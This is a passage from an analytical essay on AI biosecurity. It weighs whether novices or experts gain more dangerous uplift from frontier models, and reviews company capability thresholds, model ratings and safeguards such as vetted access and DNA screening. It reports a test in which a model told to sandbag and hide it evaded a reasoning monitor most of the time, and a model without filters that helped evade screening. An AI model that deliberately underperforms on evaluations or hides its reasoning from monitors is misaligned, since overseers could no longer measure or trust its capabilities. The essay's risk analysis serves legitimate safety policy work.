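| Anthropic CB-1 | Person or group with basic technical training | Known |
| Anthropic CB-2, before May 2026 | Moderately resourced team with experts | Novel |
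| Anthropic CB-2, since May 2026 | Anyone for whom the model replaces world-leading specialists | Novel |

According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic calls the new wording of CB-2 a clarification. Anthropic (2026) writes in its change log that it revised the threshold to track the threat better. Either way, the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model could help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace the best of them.

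The people OpenAI calls novices, and those covered by Anthropic's CB-1, would mostly count here as partly trained, so neither threshold is mainly about complete beginners. Neither company has a threshold for an expert working on a known weapon, although in the ten-step example an expert following an existing plan gained the most percentage points. A model that helped experts this much might also help people with basic training enough for the model to reach High or CB-1, but this is less likely if users need expertise to get good results from it.

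The lower thresholds also leave unclear how many people a model must enable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Applied to Righetti's estimate of 20 million STEM graduates who could afford an attempt, that would mean anywhere from 2,000 to 20 million newly capable people.

OpenAI may soon change its levels. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after a model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 version to explain a new model's rating.

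### Where the models stand

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI wrote that it was acting as a precaution and did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The rating was still precautionary in September 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra exceeded the company's indicative thresholds on three of four High tests and none of the four new Critical tests. OpenAI said further wet-lab studies might change its conclusion about High. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. Thezvi doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology but is not confident about this. An outside evaluation, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found mixed changes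 from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability.

These ratings are less informative about users than the definitions suggest. OpenAI defines High by what novices could do, but the four tests measure how well the model answers troubleshooting questions on its own, usually against a standard set by experts. The Active Site trial showed that such scores can be far from a beginner's results in a laboratory. In the Critical tests, the model predicts biological outcomes, such as how a change to a protein affects its function. These tests do not measure how much an expert gains from using the model. OpenAI also relies on expert testers and earlier laboratory studies.

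Models might also deliberately do worse on tests than they could. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it held back in the biology tests, but it shows that OpenAI might not notice if a model did.

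OpenAI also tested the ceiling more directly for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its account. Two leading experts in pandemic science asked a version of the model without safeguards for ideas about biological threats. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. This is reassuring about what the model can devise on its own, but the experts deliberately used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, so the exercise provides little evidence about what the model could add to an expert's own ideas.

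OpenAI has also begun to test the other route to Critical. An outside firm simulated a laboratory project that takes several weeks and uses harmless organisms, and measured how much of it the model could complete alone. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for concern on this test.

Anthropic has treated CB-1 as reached during 2026. *CB Threat Models* describes it as "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview and notes that the model could save even experts substantial time. In June, two weeks after changing CB-2, the company judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In the same system card, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two claims are compatible, because a model can help significantly without replacing a world-leading specialist, and the help might concern known weapons. But the old wording of CB-2 was about helping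 teams that already had experts, so it would have been harder to conclude under that wording that the model fell short. Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

An article on gentic.news argues that measurement gaps bias such findings towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. The objection has some merit for CB-2, since nobody can safely test whether a model would help experts make a working novel weapon. But Anthropic adopted protective measures for both kinds of weapon anyway, so the judgement mattered less here than it might have.

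### The case for watching experts first

Some biosecurity writers think that trials with beginners detect danger too late. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so they should be able to use a new capability long before novices can. By the time a trial shows beginners completing difficult laboratory work with a model, experts may have had the same help for a long time. A company that waited for that result before adding safeguards would have lacked them during the more dangerous period.

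The ten-step plan from earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose successive models master the steps one at a time, and any user has a 95% chance of completing a step the model has mastered. On the other steps, the novice still has a 50% chance and the expert 90%.

| Steps the model has mastered | Novice completes the plan | Expert completes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 46% |
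| 8 | 17% | 54% |
| 9 | 32% | 57% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% |

Halfway through, the expert has received more than 40% of the eventual percentage-point gain, but the novice has received only 4%. Nearly half of the novice's gain comes with the last step. Trials that counted only completed plans would show little benefit for novices until models were close to doing everything.

But this delay comes partly from what the trial measures. The novice gains 45 points on each mastered step and the expert only five, so a trial that scored the steps separately would detect the novice's gain first. The Active Site trial recorded both progress through the steps and completion, and found signs that models helped people get further but no increase in the number who finished. Trials with experts can give an earlier warning, but so can measuring novices' progress through the steps, and novices are much easier to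 recruit.

Experts also don't always gain first, as the customer-support study showed. The argument is most convincing for long projects that fail if one problem goes unsolved, and making a biological weapon is probably such a project.

Another part of the argument concerns novelty and does not depend on timing. Someone who doesn't understand the published methods is unlikely to improve on them, so help to experts could increase the maximum possible harm when the same help to novices could not. Amodei similarly warned, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that people with expertise "may be enabled to commit even larger-scale destruction than they could before".

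There is little evidence for this so far. Anthropic's trained biologists produced no plan for a catastrophe that was both greatly improved by AI help and likely to succeed, and GPT-6.2 Astra did poorly when asked for new ideas. If Montague is right that nobody can calculate how a new organism would spread, even experts with excellent design tools might not know whether they had made anything worse than what already exists. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the company worried less about entirely new threats than about "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with".

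Known pathogens can already be catastrophic. Transformer cites an estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. Modern societies have vaccines that the Aztecs lacked, but the example shows that an attacker could cause enormous harm without inventing anything. This is the main reason to care about novices even if they never make the worst possible attack more severe.

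Experts are also few, and most work in institutions where colleagues might notice misuse. But these institutions also supply the laboratory and the materials. If the US Justice Department was right about who sent the anthrax letters, the sender's institution supplied both.

### How much an attacker's skill changes the toll

To include severity in the earlier comparison, let *k* be the average harm of an expert's successful attack divided by the average harm of a novice's. In the ten-step example, the threshold was 49 novices who try for every expert who tries. If each expert success does *k* times as much harm, the threshold becomes:

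novices needed per expert ≈ 49 × *k*

| *k* | Novices needed per expert |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 3 | 147 |
| 10 | 490 |
| 100 | 4,900 |

By Righetti's figures, people without a STEM degree who could afford an attempt outnumber PhDs with wet-lab skills by about 1,300 to 1. If *k* were above about 27, experts would add more expected harm even if they were no more likely to try than anyone else. The 49 comes from an invented example, so these figures show only how much depends on *k*.

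For a contagious agent, *k* may be close to 1. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, each infected person at first infects *R* others, and the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, *z*, satisfies:

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

If *R* is 2, about 80% of people eventually catch the disease, and if *R* is 3, about 94% do. The equation doesn't depend on who released the pathogen, so a novice who managed to start an epidemic with a known pathogen would cause about as much harm as an expert using the same one. The expert would be more likely to succeed, but that advantage is already included in the chance of success. Real epidemics usually infect fewer people than the model predicts because people change their behaviour and governments respond, but these responses also depend little on the attacker's skill.

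An expert could do more harm by creating a worse pathogen. In this model, raising *R* from 2 to 3 would increase infections by less than a fifth, while making the disease ten times as lethal would multiply deaths by ten. A large *k* for contagious agents therefore depends mostly on whether someone could make a pathogen much deadlier than the known ones without making it spread less. Sandbrink thought design tools might overcome this trade-off between lethality and spread.

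The chance of success matters here too. If a new pathogen would be ten times as harmful as a known one, but an expert were a twentieth as likely to succeed with it, it would add half as much expected harm. Someone who cares most about preventing human extinction might still put the new pathogen first, because counting expected deaths gives no extra weight to a disaster from which humanity could not recover.

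*k* can be much larger for non-contagious agents. These agents harm only the people they reach directly, so the toll depends on the quantity and quality of the agent and how well the attacker delivers it, all of which take skill. Transformer puts the death toll of Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway at 14 and notes that a better-executed release could have killed hundreds and possibly thousands. Going from 14 deaths to between 300 and 3,000 corresponds to a *k* of roughly 20 to 200, which would put the threshold at about 1,000 to 10,000 novices per expert.

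But Aum had trained chemists. It lacked competence in planning the release, so the skill that makes an attack deadlier is not always scientific. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well, and most tests focus on whether a model can help someone design and produce a pathogen. If models were good at operational planning, they could make novices' attacks deadlier and bring *k* closer to 1.

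Novices therefore matter most, relative to experts, when the agent is contagious, but contagious agents may also be the hardest for them to make. In the Active Site trial, fewer than one in five novices produced even a harmless virus in a laboratory stocked for them. A low *k* means that a novice who succeeds does as much harm as an expert, but it does not make that success likely.

### What each view implies for safeguards

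If the main danger is a novice copying a known threat, it makes sense for public chatbots to withhold detail. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes an approach in which the model answers the public's questions about research that could be used for good or harm with high-level explanations that help experts, but leaves out the laboratory details a novice would need. This approach relies on the difference in skill seen across the trials, because an expert can do more with an outline than a novice can.

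Withholding dangerous details also hinders legitimate scientists. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions in a test of knowledge about biological risk, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Withholding details does less to stop a malicious expert than a novice, because the expert can often supply them.

Vetted access is meant to reduce this problem. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, the same underlying model as Astra with a different limit on what it will answer. It refused 9.4% of the questions in that test and, according to Infobae, still refuses requests to make biological weapons. Only organisations approved by OpenAI can use it, and they must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences and a credible use. They must also restrict access to authorised staff and have qualified people review the model's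 results before they inform experiments. Anthropic described a similar approach in 2024, in which it would relax some safeguards for partners after checking their trustworthiness and intended use.

Vetted access is a good compromise if novices are the main danger, since very few of them work for an approved laboratory. It is riskier if experts are the main danger, because it gives the least restricted model to the people who could do the most harm with it. Vetting would exclude a cult or a criminal group, but it might not exclude a trusted employee who had decided to do harm. A company worried mainly about experts would therefore rely less on credentials and more on checks after it grants access, such as logging requests and having a second person review sensitive work. It would also act on early signs that a model helps experts, instead of waiting for a trial in which beginners succeed.

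Chatbot safeguards also don't cover much of the software that might increase the maximum possible harm. According to Transformer, most biological design tools are open-source and have no guardrails, so a refusal by Claude or ChatGPT does not prevent a skilled person from using them.

Companies that make DNA to order screen what a customer wants and who the customer is, which can stop someone whichever AI model they used. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that governments should require a minimum standard of screening, and OpenAI called for stronger screening in 2025. Screening is probably most effective against people with little training who want a known agent, since they depend on suppliers and their order may match a list of known threats. It offers less protection against experts who already have materials or who design something new. To catch new designs, Sandbrink wanted screening tools to predict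 a protein's structure and compare it with those of known harmful agents.

Chatbots should also refuse to help people evade this screening. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate biological filters switched off, the model rarely refused such requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all of them. SecureBio found the weakness because it could test the model without the filters, since versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

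Hindustan Times reports that, according to RAND, no single safeguard can prevent misuse, and governments need to combine limits on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's aims is to use AI to speed up work on new medicines and vaccines.

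Measures that limit the harm after an attack work whoever the attacker is. Governments can prepare tests, treatments and vaccines for known pathogens, which would reduce the harm from the attacks that novices are most likely to copy. They cannot stockpile a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has seen, so against an expert with a new agent they would have to rely on noticing the outbreak early and developing a response quickly. In its 2025 plan, OpenAI listed early detection of novel pathogens among the defences that governments and companies should build outside AI models.
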